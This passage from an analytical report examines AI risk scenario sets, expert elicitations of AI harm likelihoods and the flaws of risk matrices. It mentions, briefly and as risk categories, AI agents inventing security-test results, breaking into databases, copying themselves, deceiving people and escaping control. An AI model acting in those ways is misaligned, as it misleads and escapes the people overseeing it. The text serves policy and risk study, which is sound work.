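That is a sensible choice for a study of how advanced AI might change healthcare, but it means the department planned as if a slowdown wouldn't happen. The choice also removed Open Frontier, the slower scenario with weak security, in which frequent cyber attacks disrupt critical infrastructure. The three remaining scenarios score 5, 4 and 1 for security, so the only insecure future is also the only one with a take-off. Anyone using this smaller set would find it even harder to tell the effects of speed from those of poor safety.

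### Sets from Europe and Canada

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ partly in how fast AI progresses and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. On the fast path, AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. On the gradual path, progress levels off and AI becomes a range of narrower tools.

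The Centre for Future Generations based its scenarios on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals. The answers can be combined in 512 (2⁹) ways. The Centre removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

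It considered a question about a sudden jump, which it defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) in under a month. It left this out of the nine questions on the grounds that a jump would mostly matter by making misaligned AI more likely. This is similar to GO-Science's reason for pairing speed with weak security, but here the pairing is explicit.

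In the "Plateau" scenario, one company makes a last attempt to revive progress with a huge training run. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people have time to adapt and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers strip out its safeguards. The paired endings are useful because they share the same history up to 2027, so a reader can see which events lead to each outcome.

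The Centre for Future Generations also considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions leading to it. The number of scenarios in which something happens may therefore not reflect how likely it is. For example, the Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (ones anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It said this was because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures were unlikely.

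Canada's approach was closer to national security planning. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

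The background paper described five capability trajectories: stall, plateau, fast, accelerating and exponential. The organisers combined these with two other questions, namely whether people can control the AI and how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five scenarios for their ability to show neglected security risks:

- AI stalls near its current level and becomes easier to control.
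- AI becomes advanced and mostly controllable, but society is vulnerable to misuse and gradually hands over its decisions.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control, which creates a risk of an extremely fast and destructive war.
- A single actor has superintelligence that it can control, which creates a risk of global tyranny.
- One or more superintelligent systems escape control and threaten humanity's existence.

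Unlike GO-Science's set, this one lets a planner compare two scenarios in which people can control superintelligence with one in which they can't. The comparison shows that better control would remove one kind of danger but leave others, because a controllable superintelligence would still do what its owner wanted.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the scenarios approach temporarily sets aside what is most likely. Their overview of the scenarios lists implications and possible responses but no likelihood ratings. Yet they urge governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, citing their increasing plausibility and the scale of the security risks. These reasons are unquantified judgments of likelihood and severity, the two axes of a risk matrix.

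The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a simpler set of scenarios from the OECD, which run to 2030 and range from progress stalling to progress accelerating. They mainly describe capability, so they are closer to GO-Science's three trajectories than to its five stories.

### The dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists debated whether scenarios need likelihoods long before AI planners did. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that policymakers needed likelihoods to judge how seriously to take each outcome. He argued that if experts didn't provide them, people who knew less would make up their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios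 as equally likely.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations. Future emissions depend on politics, technology and people's choices, and the twenty-first century can't be observed repeatedly, so probabilities for such scenarios would be opinions, even if they looked like measurements.

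The AI scenarios provide some support for Schneider. Researchers showed the five scenarios in the 2023 set to 32 members of the public and asked how plausible they were. Participants saw job losses and a public backlash as inevitable. Some felt that the scenario with powerful open-source AI was "already starting to happen". They disagreed about whether AI would disappoint, and some pointed to earlier waves of hype. The exercise was small and the facilitators asked for these judgements, but participants made them easily without any figures from GO-Science.

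Treating the scenarios as equally likely gives odd results, because the probabilities then depend entirely on how the authors chose to divide up the future. A reader who did this with GO-Science's five stories would give a take-off a 20% chance, while using its three trajectories would make it 33%. With the Canadian set, superintelligence by 2030 would have a 60% chance, because it features in three of the five scenarios.

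Scenario writers who give no likelihoods for their scenarios still make judgements about likelihood. One of GO-Science's findings is that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Another is that the market for frontier AI is "expected" to remain highly concentrated, although many companies and countries compete in its Open Frontier scenario. That finding only makes sense if GO-Science considers Open Frontier less likely than the alternatives. GO-Science describes the findings as recurring patterns, not predictions, and its glossary gives no percentage for "likely". But a pattern that recurs in five scenarios by the same team may only reflect the team's assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations also gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but one of its key takeaways is that non-disruptive ones are "unlikely".

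Grübler and Nakicenovic still have a point, because a published 2% chance of Take-Off would look as solid as a 2% chance of a flood, with far less evidence to support it. Experts give numerical forecasts about AI but often disagree widely, and an official could reasonably doubt that averaging their forecasts would produce knowledge.

I think whether officials need a probability depends on what they will use it for. They can do without one if they only want to find weaknesses in a plan. But when they have to decide whether to spend money on a rare disaster, they need some view of its likelihood, because refusing to spend is also a decision. They may not need a precise figure.

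### One decision, without a forecast

Suppose a department is deciding whether to build a manual backup for an essential service in case AI agents disable its computers. AI capabilities might develop gradually or suddenly over the next five years. The costs in this example are invented and include both spending and harm, in, say, millions of pounds. If development is gradual, preparing costs 15 and waiting costs 10. If it is sudden, preparing costs 110, because even a prepared service suffers some damage, and waiting costs 1,000.

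A stress test would show that waiting is slightly better in one future and far worse in the other. If a Treasury official then objected that a sudden course was far-fetched, the test could not show whether the official was right.

One way to choose is to calculate *regret*, which is how much more an option costs than the best option for the same future. If development is gradual, waiting is the best option and costs 10. Preparing costs 15, so its regret is 5. If development is sudden, preparing is the best option and costs 110. Waiting costs 1,000, so its regret is 890.

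| Option | Cost if gradual | Cost if sudden | Regret if gradual | Regret if sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 15 | 110 | 5 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 890 |

The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 5 for preparing and 890 for waiting, so under this rule the department should prepare. The rule needs no likelihoods, but the result would therefore be the same if a sudden course had a one-in-a-billion chance, when the extra 5 would almost certainly be wasted.

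A *break-even likelihood* avoids this problem. It is the chance of a sudden course at which preparing and waiting have the same *expected loss*, meaning the sum over outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss. If *p* is the chance of a sudden course:

- preparing has an expected loss of 15(1 − *p*) + 110*p*, or 15 + 95*p*;
- waiting has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, or 10 + 990*p*.

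The two are equal when 5 = 895*p*, so *p* is 5/895, or about 0.56%. Calculating from the regrets gives the same threshold, 5/(5 + 890). Preparing is cheaper on average only when *p* is above this threshold.

The department only has to judge whether the chance of a sudden course is more than about 1 in 179, or 0.56%. An official who puts it at 2% and one who puts it at 30% disagree a great deal about AI, but both should vote to prepare. Someone who wants to wait has to argue that the chance is below 0.56% or that the costs are wrong.

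The register's likelihood bands would usually be enough to settle the question. The department should wait if a sudden course scores 1 and prepare if it scores 3 or more. It would need a finer estimate only for a score of 2, because that band (0.2–1%) includes the break-even point.

### How far the answer depends on the losses and options

The break-even likelihood is only as good as the costs behind it.

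| Change to the example | Break-even likelihood |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56% |
| Waiting costs 10,000 if development is sudden | 0.05% |
| Waiting costs 200 if development is sudden | 5.3% |
| Preparing costs 600 if development is sudden, because the backup works badly | 1.2% |
| Preparing costs 45 more in both futures | 5.6% |

Reasonable people could disagree about any of these costs, and the break-even point differs by a factor of about 100 between the lowest and highest rows. Some of the argument about likelihood therefore becomes an argument about severity. This can help, because a department may know more about its own services than about the future of AI research. For example, it could test how long staff can run a hospital without computers. It helps less for the most extreme scenarios, where the loss is as uncertain as the likelihood.

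The answer also depends on which options officials consider. Suppose the department could train a small team now and build the full backup if warning signs appear. This middle course costs 12 if development is gradual and 200 if it is sudden, because the backup might come late. Waiting is then cheapest on average if the chance of sudden development is below about 0.25%, the middle course is cheapest from there to about 3.2%, and full preparation is cheapest above that.

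At a chance of 1%, the expected losses are 19.9 for waiting, 15.95 for preparing and 13.88 for the middle course. Full preparation is still the best choice under minimax regret, because the middle course has a regret of 90 if development is sudden. Someone who framed the decision as "prepare or wait" would have missed the middle course, which has the lowest expected loss.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that is then rejected can also change the choice between the others. Suppose policy A costs 5 in one future and 8 in another, while policy B costs 11 and 0. Their largest regrets are 8 and 6, so the rule selects B. If policy C is added, with costs of 0 and 20, the largest regrets become 8 for A, 11 for B and 20 for C. The rule now selects A, although the costs of A and B have not changed. A department using the rule could therefore reach a different decision depending on which rejected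 options it had considered.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a more thorough approach, *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it does badly, then try to improve it. They wait until the end to ask whether the conditions under which it still does badly are likely enough to worry about. They may still need a judgement about likelihood, but by then they know which conditions it has to cover.

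This approach could deal with the problem of speed and security in the 2026 set by letting analysts vary capability and security separately and see when a plan fails. The set has six uncertainties with five possible scores each, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and it describes five of them. Analysts would need a model that turns each combination into losses, and GO-Science's stories and scores don't provide one.

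## Expert ratings of how likely and how severe AI harms are

GO-Science left likelihoods out of its scenarios, but other organisations have asked experts to estimate them through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities. It is mainly useful when there is no record from which to calculate a frequency, as with most severe AI harms.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 272 experts from 37 countries said about 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the exercise. An Australian charity ran a smaller one in 2025 using the UK's severity bands.

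### How the MIT study worked

The team invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form and approached professional networks. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

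The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own ratings. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

Experts in the MIT study rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who thought a risk would probably do little harm, but might be disastrous, could express both views. In the UK method, by contrast, a department chooses one scenario and gives it one severity score.

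The full scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | no injuries or minor ones | under $10,000 | minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | systematic voter suppression |
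| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse |

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts were told to use the highest level when a risk could do several kinds of harm. None of the ten kinds covers harm to AI systems, so the ratings for AI welfare, one of the 24 risks, are hard to interpret.

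Experts gave separate ratings for two conditions. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the experts said

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

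| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

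"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to carry out attacks. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and covers AI systems that can deceive people, help design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

Mitigation lowered the average severity rating of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% estimated chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: the three in the table with 11% or 12%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

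These reductions don't measure what any particular policy would achieve, because the study didn't name any policies. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a figure such as a share of GDP, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different measures. They add that a higher starting figure has further to fall. That may not fully explain the differences, since power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by less, about 7 percentage points compared with 10. One expert argued that power centralisation would be hard to reduce because the companies building AI are best placed to benefit from it.

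The 10% figures apply to each risk separately. The University of Queensland (2026) summarised the finding as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, which could be misread as one estimate for AI as a whole. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single event tended to set off several catastrophes at once, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they warn against inferring a high one because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

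MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Its examples are guidelines for American dams, where an engineer assesses a particular structure and the owner can repair it or drain the reservoir. The UK register gives its pandemic scenario a likelihood of 5–25%, and officials cannot stop a virus from evolving. AI development is more like the dam because people could slow or stop it, but estimates of its risks are much less certain than an engineer's.

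### What counts as a catastrophe

Level 5, the top of the MIT scale, begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. The UK register's top band begins at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, which equates one death with at least £10 million. At the top level, financial losses therefore count at least 100 times more heavily relative to deaths on the MIT scale than on the UK scale.

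The published likelihoods don't separate catastrophes that cause a million deaths from those that cause a $100 billion loss. A planner needs to know which kind the experts had in mind, because a million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and a financial loss would not. A $100 billion loss would be enormous for one company, but it is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because estimates of some existing damage, such as the cost of cybercrime, were already above it. The change left a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion now falls. It is also unclear how to count continuing losses. An expert who added up losses of $20 billion a year would reach level 5 after five years without any single disaster. In UK terms this is a chronic risk, but it would get the same rating as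 an acute one.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 18% for power centralisation and the 21% for weapons could therefore refer to disasters of very different sizes.

The 24 risks are also categories, not the scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick's definition requires. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Some categories overlap, and others are causes of harm rather than harms. If developers racing each other released a model that helped someone make a bioweapon, experts could reasonably count the deaths under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics.

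### What the average hides

The study orders its risks by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains that this is the sum of each severity level's number multiplied by its probability. For example, if a risk has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5, its mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

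The problem is that the levels are *ordinal*, meaning that their numbers rank harms but don't measure their size. The step from level 1 to level 2 may be a few serious injuries, while the step from 4 to 5 may be hundreds of thousands of deaths, yet each adds one point. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of reaching level 1 or level 5. Measured by physical harm, the first causes at most 99 casualties, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

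Averaging can even put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose risk A has a 60% chance of level 3 and a 40% chance of level 4, while risk B has a 60% chance of level 2 and a 40% chance of level 5. A has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3.2. To compare them in money, take the upper limit of levels 2, 3 and 4 and the lower limit of level 5:

- A's expected loss is 0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $10 billion, or $4.06 billion.
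- B's expected loss is 0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $100 billion, or about $40 billion.

B's expected loss is about ten times A's, although the mean ranks it lower.

For financial loss, the upper limit of each of the first four levels is 100 times the previous one, so averaging the levels roughly averages the orders of magnitude and gives a fair idea of a typical outcome. But the mean level is a poor guide for a government mainly worried about the worst outcomes, because it gives them so little extra weight.

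This affects the real results too. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics all have a mean of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals or values, is not in the top five. Its chance of catastrophe must have been about 17% before mitigation, since mitigation reduced it by about 8 points to 9%. False information is in the top five, although its chance of catastrophe before mitigation was only 12.8%.

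An official who cares most about catastrophes should therefore rank the risks by their chance of reaching level 5. Saeri and colleagues published the data needed to do this, but the order wouldn't be firm because most of the intervals in the table overlap.

### The Australian ratings

The Australian study that The Strategist described is the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, which Greg Sadler and colleagues published on 19 August 2025 through the charity Good Ancestors. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives the details. The 64 participants had expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security or law, and they assessed five threats:

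- unreliable agents, which fail at a task and cause harm, for example by inventing the results of a security test;
- unauthorised agent actions, such as breaking into a database to complete some market research;
- misuse of open-weight models after someone removes their safeguards;
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with hacking or biological weapons;
- loss of control, for example through an AI system copying or improving itself.

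Experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. They then rated how severe the harm would be if it happened. "Moderate" starts at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million. The UK uses the same bands for deaths but calls 9–40 deaths "limited" and 41–200 "moderate".

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected over 40 deaths, or equivalent harm, if it happened |
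|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised actions | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

Fewer experts expected harm from loss of control than from any other threat, but more of them (54%) thought it would be catastrophic if it happened, meaning it would cause over 1,000 deaths or cost more than A$20 billion. The Strategist gives its likelihood as 10–20%, whereas the 18% in the table is the share of experts who thought harm was likely. The 10–20% range seems to be a single step on a fixed scale of probability phrases, similar to the British intelligence yardstick, rather than a measure of disagreement.

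The 10–20% likelihood for loss of control is the chance of an event causing moderate or greater harm, meaning at least nine deaths or equivalent harm. The severity rating describes what experts thought might follow. The chance that loss of control kills more than 1,000 Australians can't be higher than the chance of moderate or greater harm, and it could be much lower.

The Strategist makes a similar mistake when it describes loss of control as comparable in both likelihood and consequence to a pandemic in the UK assessment. The UK's 5–25% is the chance of a severe pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. A fair comparison would set that figure against the chance of an equally specific loss-of-control scenario, or set the loss-of-control estimate against the chance of any outbreak that killed at least nine people.

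The Australian and MIT results are also hard to reconcile. The MIT panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%, which falls within the Australian range for loss of control. Yet the MIT threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion, and the Australian one is nine deaths or A$20 million. The categories aren't identical, and the MIT exercise covers the world rather than a single country. Even so, smaller incidents should be much more common than global catastrophes, and a global catastrophe would probably cost Australia more than A$20 million. The similar figures suggest that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.

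### Who was asked

Participants in the MIT study know about AI risk but don't necessarily have a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters might not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried about them than other experts are.

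Letting people rate only their own fields could also raise the ratings, since someone who studies a danger full-time may have chosen it because it seemed serious. The number of people with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The sample was 68% male and 79% from Europe or North America. Nine participants worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. MIT says the panel included experts from the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, but they answered as individuals, so the results aren't an official estimate.

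The Australian study had a smaller sample and closer ties to a policy campaign. Good Ancestors used its results to recommend an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute. The two studies also weren't fully independent. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the Australian study, lists Alexander Saeri, first author of the MIT paper, as a contributor.

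Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 far lower than the MIT panel did, at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths, so some of the gap may reflect the definitions rather than disagreement between specialists and forecasters. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that comparison is also loose because the platform question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

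Experts on the MIT panel disagreed most about the extremes. Many expected substantial harm but gave very different chances of catastrophe, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, for which there is little historical evidence. An average can hide this disagreement. A mean of 20% could come from a panel that agreed the risk was serious, with everyone saying 20%, or from one in which a quarter said 80% and the rest said zero. In the second case, an official would need to find out what the minority knew or assumed.

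When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The experts may have been thinking about fields they knew less well, or about harms that the scale didn't capture.

### Checking the forecasts

People can compare a numerical forecast with what later happens, but for catastrophes they may learn little from a single result. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 21.5% chance and another gives it 1%. If it does not occur, someone who initially trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 56 to 44, because the first had given that outcome a 78.5% chance and the second 99%. If it does occur, they should favour the first by about 96 to 4, but by then it would be too late to use that information to prevent the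 catastrophe.

The experts also gave probabilities for the lower levels of harm (minor, substantial and severe), which offer a better test because each risk will end up at one level or another. Testing them would still require someone to decide how much of the harm came from AI. That may be possible for fraud, but it would be much harder for a decline in democracy, where AI is one influence among many.

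The two conditions also make the forecasts harder to score. The business-as-usual figures apply only if nobody introduces further AI-specific safeguards, and the UK has since announced spending on AI biosecurity and agent incidents. If few catastrophes occur, the forecasters could say that mitigation worked. The pragmatic-mitigations figures don't solve this, because the study never specified which measures would count.

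The experts answered in autumn 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise as AI develops. This would show whether expert opinions respond to new evidence, and officials could learn something from it before 2030.

### Using figures based on little evidence

The main objection to these numbers is that they look more reliable than they are. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. The 95% intervals can add to the false impression because they show only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. Recruiting another thousand experts would narrow the intervals, but it would not correct a mistake that all the experts shared, for example from reading the same papers.

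Explicit numbers are nevertheless easier to criticise than words. If a panel had only called AI weapons a "serious risk", nobody could have noticed that its scale equated $100,000 with one death, or that its estimates were far above those of forecasting tournaments. Numbers also let an official work out how wrong the experts would have to be to change a decision. In the earlier example of a department considering a manual backup, preparing was worthwhile if the chance of sudden AI development was above 0.56%. An estimate of 21.5% would have to be about 38 times too high before waiting was cheaper.

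That test works only if the estimate is for the event the department is worried about. Neither exercise included a question about AI agents disabling an essential service in one country, so the department would have to ask experts itself.

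## Why likelihood-and-severity rankings misplace rare catastrophes

An official with a good estimate for a rare catastrophe could still rank it too low by using a risk matrix. A matrix discards detail about how likely and how severe each risk is, and it discards the most in the corner of the grid where rare catastrophes belong. Comparing a matrix's rankings with expected losses shows how large the errors can get. Expected loss has faults too, but an official should have a reason other than the grid's layout for ranking a risk with 40 expected deaths above one with 10,000.

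### Bands with no outer limit

The lowest likelihood band in the UK register covers everything under 0.2%. A 0.19% chance and a 0.00019% chance both score 1, though one is a thousand times the other. The top severity band covers everything over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills slightly more than a thousand people scores 5, and so does one that kills a hundred million. (Counting only deaths in the UK would limit the toll to about 69 million.)

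These gaps multiply in the cell where the two bands meet. A 0.19% chance of a hundred million deaths is 190,000 expected deaths, and a 0.00019% chance of just over a thousand deaths is about 0.002. Both risks would fall in the same cell, although the first has about a hundred million times as many expected deaths. Cells in the middle of the matrix cover a much narrower range because their bands have limits at both ends. A risk that scores 3 on both scales has between 0.41 expected deaths (1% of 41) and 10 (5% of 200), a factor of about 24.

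The 2026 matrix seems to have three entries in that corner cell, including an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The matrix doesn't show which of the three is worst.

Other governments have had coarser likelihood bands. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, examined the hazard plans of US states and Canadian provinces, along with nine national registers. Of the 37 states that put a number on their rarest band, 21 set its upper limit above 1% a year. In Kansas the band covered anything up to 10% a year, so a storm expected every ten years and a disaster expected every million years would have had the same likelihood score. The UK's rarest band in that survey went no higher than about 0.01% a year, but it now reaches 0.04% for accidents and natural hazards.

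### Multiplying the scores

To turn a matrix into a ranked list, many organisations multiply the likelihood score by the severity score. Here are two risks on the UK scales:

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths | Product of scores | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% (score 4) | 200 (score 3) | 12 | 40 |
| B | 0.1% (score 1) | 10 million (score 5) | 5 | 10,000 |

A's product is more than twice B's, although B has 250 times as many expected deaths. A risk in the lowest likelihood band can score at most 5, so it always ranks below a risk that scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity. The higher-ranked risk could be a 0.2% chance of 41 deaths, or about 0.08 expected deaths.

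The scores are ordinal, like the severity levels in the MIT study, so their product doesn't measure anything. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, compares the mistake to saying that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35.

Mamuji and Etkin found formulas that multiply probability by impact in Indiana, Manitoba, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, among other places. At least 18 US states added their scores instead. Kansas used a weighted sum of probability (45%), magnitude (30%), warning time (15%) and duration (10%). If officials score each from 1 to 4, a catastrophe with the lowest score for probability and the highest for everything else gets 0.45 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.65. A trivial, brief event that happens every year without warning ranks higher, with 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.8.

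Mamuji and Etkin call adding likelihood and severity scores an error of logic, because an event that did no harm could still get a substantial score. They are right about scales with even steps. On scales where each step multiplies the underlying quantity, such as the UK's, adding the scores comes closer to expected loss than multiplying them does. Adding still ranks A above B, by 7 to 6, because the top severity band has no upper limit.

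The UK government doesn't appear to multiply scores in its national register. Its guide to the 2026 edition lists the "most significant" risks, based on likelihood and impact, without giving a formula. Mamuji and Etkin attribute a multiplicative definition of risk to the 2015 edition, but they calculated the products in their article themselves. They multiplied annual probabilities by severity scores for the UK risks, and pandemics dominated the resulting list. According to Wolters Kluwer, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on safety management does seem to use multiplication. The 12-to-5 example therefore illustrates a fault in a common way of using matrices, which local planners could easily repeat with the UK's published scores.

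### What Cox proved about matrices

Better arithmetic would solve at most part of the problem. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). He also derived rules that a matrix must follow for its priority classes to agree with expected loss. These rules have an awkward consequence for rare catastrophes.

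Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the proof. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each cell of the matrix is green (low priority), yellow or red (high priority). Cox's minimum requirement, *weak consistency*, is that every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green one.

Now suppose a cell in the leftmost column, where likelihood is lowest, is red. All risks with the same expected loss *n* lie on the curve likelihood = *n*/severity. If *n* is small enough, this curve runs down the leftmost column, through the green cell in the bottom left corner, and out along the bottom row. Part of the red cell then lies below the curve and part of the green cell lies above it, so some "high priority" risks have a smaller expected loss than some "low priority" ones, which breaks the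 requirement. Therefore no cell in the leftmost column can be red and, by the same argument, neither can any cell in the bottom row.

Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a risk directly from green to red, skipping yellow, and risks with equal expected losses should have the same colour, at least in the red and green classes. Under all three conditions, the leftmost column, which holds the least likely risks, must be entirely green. Officials who followed these sensible-looking rules would give those risks the lowest priority, however severe they were.

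Mamuji and Etkin found that Ohio's matrix included events with little or no probability in the next hundred years but capped their rank at 2 out of 5. A nuclear accident that destroyed the state would have ranked below coastal flooding.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the UK register, because the register's severity scale has no upper limit short of the whole population. This makes the corner cell harder to colour. Expected deaths there range from nearly zero to about 138,000 (0.2% of 69 million), so neither green nor red is right for every risk in the cell.

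Cox's best-known result is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. It applies when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Take a grid with two bands on each scale, divided at 0.5, and suppose every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is high on one scale and low on the other, so it counts as medium priority. Its expected loss is 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is low priority, but its expected loss is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so choosing at random would do better than following the matrix.

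Real risks don't fall exactly on a line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning about negatively correlated risks on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. They found a pair of risks ranked in the wrong order only after generating four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They did confirm that the matrix loses detail, since expected losses within the "low" class differed by a factor of 1,000.

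Cox's worst case therefore seems to be less common in practice than the theory might suggest. But the Canadian data are not evidence that rankings work well in the corner cell for rare catastrophes. Every infection had a known frequency, and the largest risks were missing because blood services had already worked to reduce them.

### The window changes the score

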